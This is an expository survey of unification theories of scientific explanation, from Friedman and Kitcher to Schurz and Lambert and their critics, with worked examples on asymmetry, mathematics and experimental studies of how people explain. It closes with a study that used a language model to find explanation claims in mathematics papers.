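The first argument concerns cases in which we know an effect but little about its cause, as when we find a footprint on a beach. Barnes uses such cases as a second type of counterexample. We can derive from the footprint that somebody walked there, but we may know too little about the walker's reasons to derive the walk from them. Jones replies that a partial derivation in the forward direction unifies more than a complete one in the backward direction. We can say that somebody had some reason to be on the beach and acted on it, which uses patterns we already have. We can also see from the vague terms what to look for next. This is a good reason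 to want forward derivations, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the backward one. We can still derive "Somebody walked exactly here" only from the footprint, and extra conclusions increase unification on Kitcher's measure.

The second argument is stronger. We can unify our beliefs by using few patterns, and also by using patterns that belong to the same family. The pattern for predicting Newton's particles belongs to the large family of origin-and-development patterns. Barnes could assemble a rival family of backward patterns, but Jones argues that it would yield less, because increasing entropy erases traces of past events.

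If we mix a litre of water at 20°C with a litre at 80°C, for example, and no heat escapes, we get two litres at 50°C. We get the same result from a litre at 30°C and a litre at 70°C, or from two litres already at 50°C. We can therefore derive the final temperature from the initial ones, but not the reverse. If much of the world is like this, forward patterns will yield many conclusions that backward patterns don't.

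This argument establishes a direction for explanations of things like water, towers and mountains, provided that we describe them by properties such as temperature and shape. It does not help with Barnes's particles. If we knew the position and velocity of every molecule in the mixed water, and the molecules obeyed Newton's laws, we could derive the earlier temperatures. So the advantage of forward patterns disappears when our description is complete, as it is in the situation Barnes and Gijsbers imagine. Jones also says that backward patterns cannot derive conclusions about the present and future, but this seems to be mainly a fact about us. We have records of the past and none of the future, so we have little to start from when we reason backwards.

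Mulnix also quotes Gerhard Schurz's version of the objection, which does not mention time. Suppose A causes B, the law is deterministic, and A happens if and only if B does. Any third event is then correlated as strongly with A as with B, so we unify just as much by deriving A from B as by deriving B from A. Schurz accepts that unification cannot supply the direction of explanation here, and he and Karel Lambert added separate causal principles to their theory. Mulnix thinks he concedes too much. But nothing is lost in going from A to B or from B to A, so the argument from entropy does not apply to them.

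Other defenders of unification question the assumption behind these examples. They say that the direction of explanation should depend on empirical facts, and that we cannot know it a priori. On this view, unification's failure to give a direction in an imagined world of Newtonian particles is no objection to it. Perhaps explanation in such a world never runs in only one direction, and we think otherwise because we are used to a world in which cups break and never reassemble themselves.

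This reply makes Kitcher's position much easier to defend, and it fits his view that there are no truths about causes independent of our search for order. But Friedman tested his theory against our shared judgements about what explains what, and Kitcher uses the tower in the same way. If we may dismiss the judgement that the throw explains the ball's height and not the reverse, we need a reason to keep the judgement about the tower. A defender who trusts only judgements about the actual world still lacks such a reason, because balls and towers are both actual, and the calculation for the ball runs backwards as easily as the one for imaginary particles.

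Stefan Petkov, in *Explanatory unification and conceptualization* (2015), cites the standing criticism that unification alone cannot solve the asymmetry or irrelevance problems. He proposes that a theory's core concepts help determine which of its unifications are explanatory. This may work, but it gives a community's concepts an even larger role in the measure than Kitcher did by requiring projectable predicates.

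### What the community does not know

The origin-and-development pattern can derive the height of the tower only if K contains the tower's history, and Gijsbers points out that K may not. Archaeologists might find a pillar in a desert and have no idea who built it, but still work out from its shadow that it is 30 feet tall. The shadow pattern then yields a conclusion that the origin-and-development pattern does not. Nobody knows the history of a great many objects, so the shadow pattern could yield more than enough extra conclusions to justify including it.

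Jones's idea of a partial derivation can help here. Suppose K contains the generalization that pillars have the height their builders planned. K includes everything that follows from its members, so it contains the statement that somebody planned a pillar 30 feet tall. We can then derive the height from the plan, which makes the shadow pattern superfluous again. It doesn't matter that we learned about the plan from the shadow, because Kitcher's definitions, unlike Friedman's, don't depend on the evidence for a premise. But this approach is less convincing for a boulder of unknown origin, where we may know only that some process gave the boulder its present size, and a pattern that allows such a premise is hardly stringent.

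Gijsbers also argues that K's gaps can turn an accident into an explanation. Suppose a tornado has destroyed a town, and the only surviving record lists each inhabitant, the clubs he belonged to and whether he was bald. Everyone in the local Rotary club was bald. We can then use this pattern:

1. X was a member of the Rotary.
2. All members of the Rotary were bald.
3. Therefore, X was bald.

Nobody thinks that John was bald because he was in the Rotary, but if the club had 200 members, one additional pattern yields 200 additional conclusions. (C) does not rank the larger set of patterns above the smaller one, since the new pattern has no counterpart in the smaller set. But to reject the shadow pattern, Kitcher had to say that a large enough gain in conclusions outweighs other losses, so he can hardly object to the same reasoning here.

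The requirement of projectable predicates doesn't obviously exclude this pattern. "Bald" and "member of the Rotary" are ordinary predicates that we use in other generalizations. According to Kitcher, the statement that no emerald has a mass greater than 1,000 kilograms seems accidental, although each of its predicates is projectable. As the number of members grows, we might suspect that the club admitted only bald men. But then being bald would help explain why John was a member, so the pattern would reverse the order of explanation.

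Kitcher's best reply is that better information would remove the problem. If we knew the men's ages and genes, the patterns that explain baldness in general would cover the Rotary members too, and the pattern about the club would be superfluous. Kitcher defines correct explanations as those that belong to the explanatory store in the limit of inquiry, so the Rotary derivation might be acceptable relative to what we know now without being correct. The same reply covers the pillar if someone eventually discovers its history. Gijsbers regards any restriction to ideal information as a heavy concession, because Kitcher wanted to avoid such idealizations. The reply also fails to explain why we reject the Rotary explanation now, before anyone has found the men's medical records.

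Gijsbers gives a related example about laws. No member of the Rotary belonged to the town's Luxuriant Flowing Hair Club, because all members of the Rotary were bald and bald people could not join the other club. This is a good explanation. But Kitcher suggested that laws are the universal premises of accepted explanations, which would make "all members of the Rotary were bald" a law. The example seems to refute that account of laws. It is a weaker objection to Kitcher's account of explanation, since on his view a derivation does not explain merely because it uses a law.

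### Asymmetry without causes

A causal theory can handle the tower, the salt and the Rotary, but Kitcher argues that there is more to explanation than causes. Over a century, for instance, the hospitals of a city record about 1.04 male births for every female birth. A full causal history of this ratio would include every conception and pregnancy, but most of that information is irrelevant. The explanation is that natural selection favours equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and that more males than females die before reaching it.

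Kitcher finds the problems of asymmetry and irrelevance in mathematics too, where nothing causes anything. The philosopher Paul Humphreys asked him whether mathematicians really give explanations and, if so, whether we could learn anything about science from them. Kitcher answered that mathematical knowledge is similar to the rest of scientific knowledge, and that mathematicians criticize proofs for failing to explain. He thinks the burden of argument is on anyone who wants to treat mathematics separately from the rest of science.

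His example of irrelevance is the intermediate zero theorem. If a function has derivatives of every order, and is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, then it is zero somewhere in between. The quick argument is that one can draw its graph without lifting the pencil, so the graph has to cross the axis. Early in the nineteenth century, Bernard Bolzano accepted that this argument convinces people the theorem is true but denied that it explains why. He objected that a theorem about numbers and functions should not depend on facts about curves.

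The quick argument leaves out that the theorem depends on the real numbers having no gaps. For example, the function x² − 2 is −1 when x is 1 and 2 when x is 2, and it is zero in between, at √2. If fractions were the only numbers, it would never be zero, because √2 is not a fraction. Having no gaps means that any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Let c be the least upper bound of the points in the interval where the function is negative. If the function were negative at c, it would still be negative slightly to the right of c, so c would not be an upper bound. If it were positive at c, it would also be positive slightly to the left, so there would be a smaller upper bound. It must therefore be zero at c.

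Bolzano looked for a proof of this kind, and Karl Weierstrass later completed the work. The proof assumes only that the function is continuous, so it also covers continuous functions that are too jagged to draw, which the pencil argument does not. Kitcher thinks the second proof is explanatory because it is more general. He makes a similar point about the formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree. Mathematicians had derived each formula with its own tricks, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought these derivations didn't show why such formulas exist. Évariste Galois later found a single criterion that covers all four cases.

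Khalifa and colleagues apply a closely related theorem to temperature. At every moment, two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. Suppose one point is 3° warmer than the point opposite it. If we walk halfway around the equator, always comparing our temperature with that at the opposite point, the difference changes from +3° to −3°. Temperature varies continuously, so the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. No account of the local weather would explain why such a pair must always exist. We can't derive the theorem from the temperatures, so the explanation runs in only one direction. This makes the case easier to handle than the tower, where both derivations are valid.

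Kitcher's example from group theory, by contrast, does have two valid derivations. A group is a set with an operation, usually written as multiplication, that combines any two members into a third. The operation is associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). There is an identity element 1, such that a1 = 1a = a for every a, and every a has an inverse a⁻¹, such that aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = 1. It follows that division is unique wherever it is possible. That is, if ax = ay, then x = y, because we can multiply both sides on the left by a⁻¹. (The same goes for xa = ya.)

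For a finite set, we can also go the other way and derive the identity and the inverses from the division property. Take a set with n members and multiply each of them by a. The division property guarantees that the n products are all different, so they make up the whole set. One of them must be a, so ae = a for some e. Then aeb = ab for any b, and cancelling a gives eb = b. A similar argument gives be = b, so e is the identity. Since e is also one of the n products, ax = e for some x, and this x is the inverse of a.

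Mathematicians prefer to start with the identity and the inverses, and some call these axioms more natural. Kitcher takes this to be the asymmetry problem again. In his view, deriving the identity from the division property is like deriving the height of a tower from its shadow. He traces the asymmetry to infinite sets, where only the derivation that starts with the identity and the inverses still works. For example, addition on the positive integers is associative and has the division property, since if a + x = a + y, then x = y. But there is no identity, because 0 is not a positive integer. The derivation of the identity fails here because adding 1 to every positive integer gives 2, 3, 4 and so on, which are all different but don't make up the whole set, since 1 is missing.

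This is Kitcher's best case because the preferred derivation has a wider range, anyone can check this without asking a mathematician which derivation feels right, and a causal theory does not apply. Unification is not the only alternative to a causal theory, however. Jansson (2015), in *Explanatory asymmetries*, also looks for a non-causal source of explanatory direction, in the conditions under which laws apply.

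But the example depends on how we state the division property. Suppose we require division to be always possible, instead of unique wherever it is possible, so that for any a and b there must be an x such that ax = b and a y such that ya = b. The positive integers under addition fail this requirement, since no positive integer added to 5 gives 3. For any nonempty set with an associative operation, finite or infinite, the requirement is equivalent to having an identity and inverses. Each can then be derived from the other with the same generality. If mathematicians still regard the identity and inverses as more fundamental, Kitcher needs some other reason for the preference, just as he does for the ball and for Barnes's particles.

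## Schurz and Lambert's balance of data and hypotheses, from 1994

Deriving each fact from itself can score well on Kitcher's count of patterns. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid this by returning to Friedman's idea of counting statements. In their 1994 theory, unification depends on which of our beliefs we can derive from others and which we have to accept without a derivation. They also treat observations and hypotheses differently. Accepting a hypothesis lowers unification unless it lets us derive enough observations or replaces enough other hypotheses.

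### The cognitive corpus

Schurz and Lambert start from a subject, who can be a single person or a community. The subject's *cognitive corpus* consists of the subject's relevant beliefs and the arguments the subject has mastered, which can be deductive, inductive or probabilistic.

A *relevant representation* breaks beliefs down into their smallest elements. It is meant to solve the problem of counting conjunctions, which had troubled Hempel and Friedman. If somebody believes P and Q, the representation contains P and Q separately, but not the conjunction "P and Q". If it contains "all F are G", it does not also contain "everything that is both F and H is G". Schurz (2014), in *Unification and Explanation*, points out that logically equivalent sets of beliefs always have the same elements, so rewording a theory cannot change the count.

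One of his examples is the pair "p or q" and "p or not q", whose only relevant element is p. Likewise, if a law holds both for things that are H and for things that are not H, the element is the law without the restriction. Salmon's three parts of Newton's law of gravitation therefore count as one law, even though each part has its own evidence. This removes the feature of Friedman's count that split well-tested laws into parts.

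The count still depends on which predicates are basic. "All emeralds are green" is one element in English, but at least two in a language whose basic words are Goodman's "grue" and "bleen".

### Costs and gains

Schurz and Lambert divide the relevant beliefs into *basic* and *assimilated* phenomena. The subject must be able to infer all the assimilated phenomena from the basic ones with arguments that he or she has mastered. There are usually several ways to make this division, and the right one is whichever gives the highest total under these rules:

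| | Basic | Assimilated |
|---|---|---|
| Observation (datum) | 0 | Gain |
| Hypothesis | Cost | 0 |

New observations do not lower the unification score, so they count as zero until we can derive them. An assimilated hypothesis also counts as zero, because we have already counted the hypotheses it follows from against the score. Schurz and Lambert also require that a new hypothesis always lower the score by more than assimilating one datum raises it, and that complex hypotheses lower it more than simple ones.

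Schurz and Lambert describe unification as coherence minus circularity. Two speculations that follow from each other are coherent, but one of them has to stay in the basis, where it counts against unification, and the pair adds nothing to it if no observation follows from them.

Schurz and Lambert give no numbers, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose a law subtracts 5 from the total and each assimilated observation adds 1. We have observed that some samples are copper and that they conduct electricity. If we accept the law that all copper conducts, we can derive that each sample conducts from the observation that it is copper. The observations that the samples are copper stay in the basis, where they count zero.

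| Change | Cost | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law assimilates one observation | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| One law assimilates ten observations | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Ten laws assimilate one observation each | −50 | +10 | −40 |

Weber and Van Dyck (2002), in *Unification and explanation*, criticized Schurz's version of the theory. According to Schurz, one of their complaints was that it gave no reason to prefer one law to many when explaining several facts of the same kind. The last two rows show that this is wrong, because every extra law counts against unification.

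The same rules apply to Friedman's gas example. If the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law and the law of specific heats each count 5 against a basis, a basis that contains all three has a total of 15. Replacing them with a kinetic theory that counts 12 and yields all three would reduce the total by 3. The rules also handle Kitcher's example of adiabatic expansion. If the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics are already in the basis, deriving the law of adiabatic expansion from them reduces the total by another 5. On Roche and Sober's repair of Friedman, by contrast, two laws could not together explain one result.

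### Why self-derivation earns nothing

A datum counts as assimilated only if we can infer it from the basis. If our only argument for it starts from the datum itself, it has to stay in the basis and counts as zero. Deriving each of Mendel's 50 results from itself therefore gains nothing, however strict the filling instructions are. But a law that yields all 50 from the parents' alleles can gain a lot.

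The theological patterns do even worse. To explain ten facts by saying that God wants them, we need ten new hypotheses about what God wants and a law that whatever God wants happens. Schurz and Lambert hold that each hypothesis about God's wishes subtracts more from the total than the fact it explains adds. If each one subtracts 2 and the other weights stay the same, the total is 10 − 20 − 5 = −15. Roland's trick of putting "God willed that" in front of each premise fails for much the same reason, since it adds hypotheses without yielding any new observations.

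Unlike Kitcher's measure, this solution requires somebody to sort beliefs into data and hypotheses. That is easy enough for beliefs about copper and God's wishes, but it is unclear how to do it in pure mathematics, which has no experiments in the ordinary sense. If every theorem counts as a hypothesis, theorems derived from the axioms add nothing to the score, so ten theorems score the same as ten thousand derived from the same axioms. To reward a mathematical theory for how much it proves, we would have to decide which theorems to treat as data.

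### Causes added by hand

These rules do not determine the direction of an explanation. If a tower's height and the length of its shadow have equal weight as data, we gain as much by deriving the height from the shadow as by doing the reverse.

Schurz and Lambert therefore add a theory of causation to the corpus. They count the full gain only for derivations that are deductive and go from causes to effects, so deriving the tower's height from its shadow counts for only a fraction. They justify this preference by saying that knowing a cause lets us control its effect as well as predict it. This gives the right answer for the tower, but Gijsbers points out that it abandons Kitcher's aim of deriving causation from unification.

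Schurz later tried to justify the causal principles themselves. In *Causality and Unification* (2015), he argues that they unify two kinds of statistical fact. One is *screening off*. Barometer readings are correlated with storms, but the correlation disappears if we look only at cases with the same atmospheric pressure. The other is *linking up*, in which two unrelated quantities become correlated once we hold a third fixed. A tower's height is unrelated to the angle of the sun, but if we consider only shadows 839.5 feet long, a 1,454-foot tower means the sun is at 60° and an 839.5-foot tower means it is at 45°.

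Schurz claims that directed causal connections are the best explanation of both phenomena, and perhaps the only one. In the barometer case, pressure is a common cause, while in the tower case, the shadow is a common effect of the tower and the sun. Schurz and Gebharter (2016), in *Causality as a theoretical concept*, compare causation to Newtonian force, which we also understand through the axioms of a theory rather than a single definition.

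This is a much better answer than adding a bonus for causes, because the statistics give us a reason to derive the shadow from the height. But it needs a suitable third quantity, so it does not solve Schurz's own earlier example, in which A happens exactly when B does and everything else is correlated equally with both.

The causal bonus also does not distinguish laws from accidental generalizations. As Gijsbers notes, a generalization is included in the basis if it assimilates enough data, so "all members of the Rotary are bald" qualifies if the club is big enough. But a law may have few instances or none. Newton's first law, for example, describes how a body moves when no force acts on it, and there may be no such body.

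The unspecified weights cause another problem. In the copper example, ten samples are enough if the law subtracts 5 from the total, but not if it subtracts 12, because 10 − 12 = −2. Schurz and Lambert's conditions establish only that one datum is too few and that some larger number is enough. Their ordering is therefore partial, like Kitcher's. They are still in a somewhat better position than he is, because anyone who chooses the weights can calculate a total, whereas Kitcher gives no way to quantify stringency.

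### Must an explanation unify?

In 1999 Schurz proposed that the premises of an explanation must be "less in need of explanation" than its conclusion. He took this to mean that an answer can be explanatory only if it makes the whole corpus more coherent. His example is an observer in a third-floor office who sees a colleague, Peter, fall past the window. Hearing that the fire brigade is testing a new jumping sheet at the building would help explain this. Hearing that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier would not, although that is a cause of what the observer saw and the laws of motion connect the two.

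Gijsbers argues against Schurz using Schurz's own example. He asks in what sense the fire brigade's test needs less explanation than the fall. The difference cannot be that the test is likely and the fall unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that the brigade is testing a sheet with Peter today, and the test guarantees that he will fall past the window, then the chance of the fall is at least 1%.

Schurz meant that a fact needs explaining when we have no plausible "how-possible" explanation of it, not when it is improbable. We give such an explanation by showing that the event is truly random, or by deriving it from theories we accept and conditions that are compatible with our beliefs, even if we don't believe those conditions hold. Gijsbers answers that any how-possible explanation of the test is also one of the fall, since we can join the two arguments. We can also easily think of others,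 for instance that an angry customer threw Peter out of the window. The observer never doubted that the fall was possible, but wants to know why it happened.

Schurz replies that a corpus contains arguments as well as beliefs. Before hearing about the fire brigade, the observer had no argument from a jumping-sheet test to the fall, so there was nothing to connect. The answer supplies that argument along with the new fact. This is consistent with his theory, but it is hard to believe that anyone who knows what a jumping sheet is for would lack the argument. The reply also doesn't resolve the case of the angry customer, because if the observer already had an argument from angry customers to falling colleagues, the fall never needed explaining on Schurz's definition.

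Weber and Van Dyck offer another counterexample, which Schurz discusses. Truckers break the speed limit more often than car drivers do because more of them have radar detectors, and having a detector leads people to speed. Suppose that 50% of truckers and 10% of car drivers have detectors, and that 60% of people with detectors speed but only 20% of people without them do. (These figures are invented.) If being a trucker makes no other difference, the shares who speed are:

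- Truckers: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
- Car drivers: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%

The fact that truckers have more detectors is as puzzling as the fact that they speed more. Weber and Van Dyck still count the detectors as an explanation of the speeding, because this shows what to change if we want less of it. Schurz prefers to say that truckers speed because their income depends more on the miles they drive. That is more satisfying, but the detectors still explain something, as he more or less concedes.

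By 2014 Schurz denied that he regarded unification as necessary for explanation. He compared the concept of explanation to the concept of a bird. Typical birds have wings and fly, but some don't fly, and no list of conditions covers every case. Similarly, he said, a typical explanation makes its conclusion expectable, cites causes and unifies, but some explanations do only one of these. On this view, his requirement about premises describes an ideally satisfying explanation. The position is sensible, but it looks like a retreat from what he wrote in 1999, and by taking it he concedes Gijsbers's main point.

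Gijsbers and Schurz disagree about what unification contributes. Gijsbers's best example is Max Planck's postulate that light comes in quanta, which explained the spectrum of black-body radiation but broke many connections physicists had made with the wave theory of light. Most physicists, including Planck, did not accept it at first. Gijsbers says that anyone who did believe it had a perfectly good explanation. In his view, we prefer unifying explanations only because we find their premises easier to believe. Schurz draws the opposite conclusion from a similar example. In 1913 Niels Bohr's postulates about electrons predicted the spectrum of hydrogen but conflicted with classical mechanics, and most physicists did not find them a satisfying explanation.

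The physicists' dissatisfaction fits both views, since they may have doubted that the postulates were true or felt that they did not understand them. To separate the two views, we have to imagine someone who is certain of a disunifying premise. That person would know why hydrogen has its spectrum, which supports Gijsbers. But they would also have a new puzzle about how the postulates fit with the rest of physics, and it seems reasonable to say that their overall understanding might not have increased. Friedman's claim that understanding is global may still hold for understanding even if it fails as a definition of explanation.

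Gijsbers himself later moved in this direction. In *Unification as a Measure of Natural Classification* (2014), he uses an amended version of Schurz and Lambert's measure to capture what Pierre Duhem called natural classification, through which we learn something about nature without explaining it.

### A measure that names its subject

Friedman and Kitcher referred to what a community accepts, but Schurz and Lambert also include the arguments that the subject has mastered. Their definition therefore isn't audience-independent in the strict sense, as they acknowledge. The same textbook can unify an expert's beliefs but not a beginner's. The students Kuhn describes, who can state Newton's laws but can't do the exercises, have added the laws to their hypotheses without assimilating any data, so by this measure learning the laws by heart has made their beliefs less unified.

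That seems reasonable to say about the students, and it does not make the measure subjective. Given the same weights, anyone who knows what a student believes and can derive should get the same score for that student. In this respect the measure fits Friedman's comparison of understanding with rational belief.

The drawback is that we can't calculate the score without finding out what somebody can do. If we counted every valid argument as mastered, the score would no longer depend on anyone's abilities, but a derivation a million lines long would then assimilate its conclusion just as fully as one of three lines.

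## Whether a more unified account is better understood

Unlike Schurz and Lambert's score, Friedman's and Kitcher's measures don't depend on which arguments a person has mastered. Unless readers tend to understand the more unified of two accounts better, these measures can't replace asking readers.

Few philosophers doubt that unification is a merit in a theory, and Mulnix points out that even Hempel counted it as one. But unification can be a merit without being a measure of understanding. Roche and Sober suspect that unified theories appeal to us partly because they have better evidence, which would not show whether anyone understands them.

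The claim that unification measures understanding could be a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, understanding the world just means having a unified picture of it, and nothing we learn about readers could count against the claim. The claim could instead predict that people can do more with an account after reading it if the account is more unified. Anyone who wants to use a unification score instead of asking readers needs this prediction to be true.

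### Counting mysteries

In a second 1992 paper, Barnes argued that Friedman's account of understanding is inconsistent. Friedman allowed the premises of an explanation to be mysterious. Barnes takes this to imply that derivation alone never makes a fact less mysterious, because the premises are either mysterious too or follow from deeper premises that are. He calls this derivational skepticism. But Friedman also held that we understand the world better when it contains fewer independent phenomena, and Barnes thinks this is plausible only if each underived phenomenon is a mystery and each derived one is not.

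The gas laws illustrate the problem. Before the kinetic theory, physicists had three laws they could not derive, and so three mysteries. Afterwards they could derive all three from one underived law, that molecules obey mechanics. This leaves one mystery if deriving a law removes its mystery, and four if it doesn't. Friedman needs the number to be one, but then each derivation makes its conclusion easier to understand, so understanding is not purely global. Barnes prefers a causal account, on which we understand an event by knowing what caused it.

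Mulnix answers that the objection misses the point, since Friedman accepted explanations with mysterious premises. She adds that Friedman was concerned with laws, while Barnes's objection is about events. This second reply doesn't seem to help, because the same problem arises in the gas example, which contains only laws.

She also argues that causal explanations can coexist with unifying ones, and borrows Salmon's example of a helium balloon in an aeroplane. The balloon moves towards the front of the cabin when the plane speeds up for take-off. A physicist can explain that air molecules crowd towards the back and push the balloon forwards. Or the physicist can cite Einstein's principle that acceleration has the same effects as gravity, so the balloon moves away from the back of the cabin for the same reason that it rises from the ground. Salmon thought that both explanations were correct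 and that which one to give depends on the context. If so, the more unifying explanation is not always the one that a particular questioner needs.

Friedman could avoid the inconsistency by not talking about mysteries. The number of laws that physicists accept without deriving them falls from three to one, regardless of what anyone finds mysterious. But he would then need another reason to think that accepting fewer underived laws means understanding more.

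### Understanding the premises

Shaffer (2020), in *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding*, argues that there is no reason to think a more unified account is better understood. He starts from an old regress argument. If we can understand something only by relating it to something we already understand, then we must understand the premises of an explanation before it can help us, and the same goes for whatever explains those premises. Friedman answered that science replaces several puzzles with one. Shaffer agrees with Friedman that the premises need not be familiar, but insists that we must still understand them in some sense.

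He gives three examples of a small set of premises that yields many facts without yielding understanding:

- A community attributes everything that happens to a single inscrutable power.
- String theory uses fewer basic concepts than general relativity and quantum mechanics together, but its mathematics is arguably harder than that of either.
- A set of axioms contradicts itself, so every statement follows from it.

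The inconsistent axioms are the weakest example, since Kitcher assumes that the accepted statements are consistent and takes all his premises from them. The inscrutable power does badly under Schurz and Lambert's rules if we need a new hypothesis about what it does in each case. String theory is more of a problem, although its complexity would lower its score on a measure that counted symbols as well as concepts.

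More importantly, Shaffer distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Reductive understanding comes from seeing that many facts follow from a few. Semantic understanding is knowing what a theory's basic terms mean. He quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that the concepts needed in a new field are often unclear at first and that physicists later refine or replace them. Shaffer holds that until they do, scientists can use a theory that relies on those concepts, but it does not fully explain anything.

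This distinction exposes a gap in Friedman's reply to Scriven. Even if physicists can explain things by the behaviour of particles without being able to explain that behaviour, they may still need to know what "particle" means. The distinction also suggests a way to stop the regress, because we can grasp what a premise means without being able to explain why it is true.

Counting an account's laws or patterns cannot show whether a reader understands it. If every scientific term in a textbook were consistently replaced with a nonsense word, the derivations would still be valid and the number of laws and patterns would not change. But a reader who didn't know what the nonsense words stood for would learn nothing about gases or planets. So at best, the count measures what an account offers to someone who already knows its vocabulary.

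Shaffer also objects that nobody could find the most unified system of beliefs, because even checking a small system for consistency can take too long. A truth table for 100 independent sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰. Much faster methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case. The objection is serious if understanding requires us to compare all possible systems, but less so if scientists only compare the systems that somebody has proposed, as Kitcher's principle allows.

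### Skill and intelligibility

In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that understanding depends on the people who use a theory as well as on the theory. Scientists, he argues, can explain phenomena only with theories that are intelligible to them. Under his proposed test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations.

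Suppose we heat a gas in a sealed metal box. Somebody who finds the kinetic theory intelligible can see at once that the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A student may get the right pressure from the Boyle-Charles law and still be unable to see why it rises.

Unification can make a theory easier to use in this way, but so can other qualities, such as being easy to visualize or citing causes. Which of them helps depends on the scientists' skills. A physicist trained in abstract mathematics may get more from a single general principle, while an engineer may get more from a picture of the mechanism. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) adds that the theories that count as intelligible can change over time.

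This resembles the fashion view that Friedman rejected, but it is more precise. The test is the same in every period, and whether somebody passes it is a matter of fact, so this view doesn't make understanding subjective. On this view, though, we can't tell from the derivations alone whether a given person will understand them.

### A defence of objective understanding

Bangu (2017), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, tries to defend the idea that unification gives objective understanding. He accepts Friedman's global kind of understanding but agrees with critics that an explanation should also help us understand the particular thing it explains. He argues that unification can do this too.

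His main example is Kepler's third law. If p is the time a planet takes to go around the sun and A is half the length of its orbit's longest axis, the law says that p²/A³ is the same for every planet. From Newton's theory we can derive a more informative version:

p²/A³ = 4π²/(GM)

Here G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun, so the ratio depends on the mass of the central body. For instance, Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so the ratio for its moons should be about a thousand times as large. Newton's theory also corrects the law slightly, because M should strictly be the combined mass of the sun and the planet. Similarly, the kinetic theory shows that the constant in the gas law depends on the number of molecules.

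Bangu uses this to answer the problem of conjunctions. If we join Kepler's law and Boyle's law with "and", we can derive each only in its original form, but a genuine unifier lets us derive an improved version. Someone could object that we might join the improved versions instead. Bangu replies that this conjunction would still mention planets, the sun and gas molecules, whereas Newton's theory needs only point masses and forces. He therefore requires a unifying theory to reduce the number of kinds of thing in the world.

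The examples support Bangu's claim that unification can improve our understanding of individual laws, which is more than Friedman offered in reply to the problem Barnes raised. The requirement about kinds of thing is less convincing, because we need a language in which to count kinds, just as Kitcher needed one to count patterns. The requirement is also very demanding. Bangu holds that Maxwell did not fully unify electricity and magnetism, because the electric and magnetic fields remained distinct in his theory, and only Einstein's special relativity reduced them to one thing. Bangu accepts that explanations meeting his standard are rare, so a measure based on it would give a score of zero to most of what scientists and mathematicians call explanations.

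More importantly, he assumes that understanding something differs from merely feeling that one does, and he sets aside the complication that someone has to grasp an explanation. So he shows that a unified theory can provide more understanding, but whether readers gain it is a question for psychologists.

### What explaining does to learners

In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested whether trying to explain things makes people look for broad patterns. They showed participants drawings of eight robots of two types. Participants could correctly sort six of the robots by body shape, or all eight by a less obvious pattern in the shape of the feet. Some participants had to explain why each robot might belong to its type, while others had to describe it.

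The people who explained were more likely to discover the pattern that covered every robot, while those who described remembered more details of the individual robots. In further experiments, explaining also led to more discoveries than thinking aloud or studying freely.

This is good evidence that people look for unifying patterns when they explain, but it does not show that a unifying pattern helps someone who gets it from a textbook or a machine. The participants found the pattern themselves, and finding it may be part of what helped them.

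Searching for patterns can also mislead people. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder gave people categories in which the obvious pattern had exceptions. Participants could still learn every item by memorizing its features, but those who had to explain learned less well because they kept trying to apply the pattern. An account is more unified when it covers more cases with one pattern, and this experiment suggests that such a pattern can draw readers' attention away from the cases it doesn't cover.

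Other experiments tested which explanations people prefer. *Explanatory Coherence in Social Explanations* (Read and Marcus-Newhall, 1993) described a woman who was tired, had gained weight and felt sick. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which covers all three facts, to explanations that cover only one. This fits the unificationist idea that it is better to explain three facts with one premise than with three.

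But people don't always prefer wider scope. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Scope* (Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer, 2011) compared explanations that covered the same observed facts but differed in how many unobserved ones they predicted. Suppose one disease causes a rash and another causes a rash and a fever. A patient has a rash, and nobody has checked for fever. People tend to think the patient has the first disease, even when they have no reason to consider it more common.

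Kitcher's measure counts every accepted conclusion that a pattern yields, whether or not anyone has observed it directly. Schurz and Lambert's measure gives credit only for observations, which is closer to the preferences found in the two studies of scope, but it doesn't penalize an explanation for predicting things that nobody has checked. Both studies measured which explanation people favoured, not how well they understood it.

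### Explanation in mathematicians' papers

Mathematicians' writing also provides evidence. D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, searched 5,000 research papers for passages about why a mathematical result is true. Earlier researchers had counted words such as "explain", but mathematicians also use that word when explaining notation or calculations, and they often discuss explanation without it. D'Alessandro therefore used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the papers, in 200 batches of 25.

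The first pass returned far too many weak cases. D'Alessandro then instructed the model to filter its own results strictly and discard at least half, which left about 1,250 cases from about 735 papers. He estimates that 20% of these cases are clear, 60% are borderline and 20% are poor. Applying the same proportions to the papers, he concludes that at least 3% of the 5,000 contain a clear claim about explanation, and at least 12% contain one that is borderline or better.

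According to Gemini, the most common way to explain a result is to show that apparently different things are instances of one deeper structure. The instructions may have inflated this apparent support for unification, because they listed proofs that "unify different cases" among the things to look for and included a long extract from an encyclopedia article about theories of explanation. The filter counteracted this to some extent by requiring the model to drop cases that merely fell under a general principle, unless the author linked this to explaining why something is true. It is hard to say what the model would have found without these instructions.

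D'Alessandro also asked which cases were hardest for Kitcher's theory. Gemini named three types:

- Some explanations concern a single step, such as why a particular entry in an algorithm always leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a power of a prime.
- Others make a puzzling construction clear by pointing out one connection, without showing that it belongs to a widely used pattern.
- Others explain why a general pattern fails, as when a mathematician traced the failure of a conjecture to an unusual feature of one arrangement of lines.

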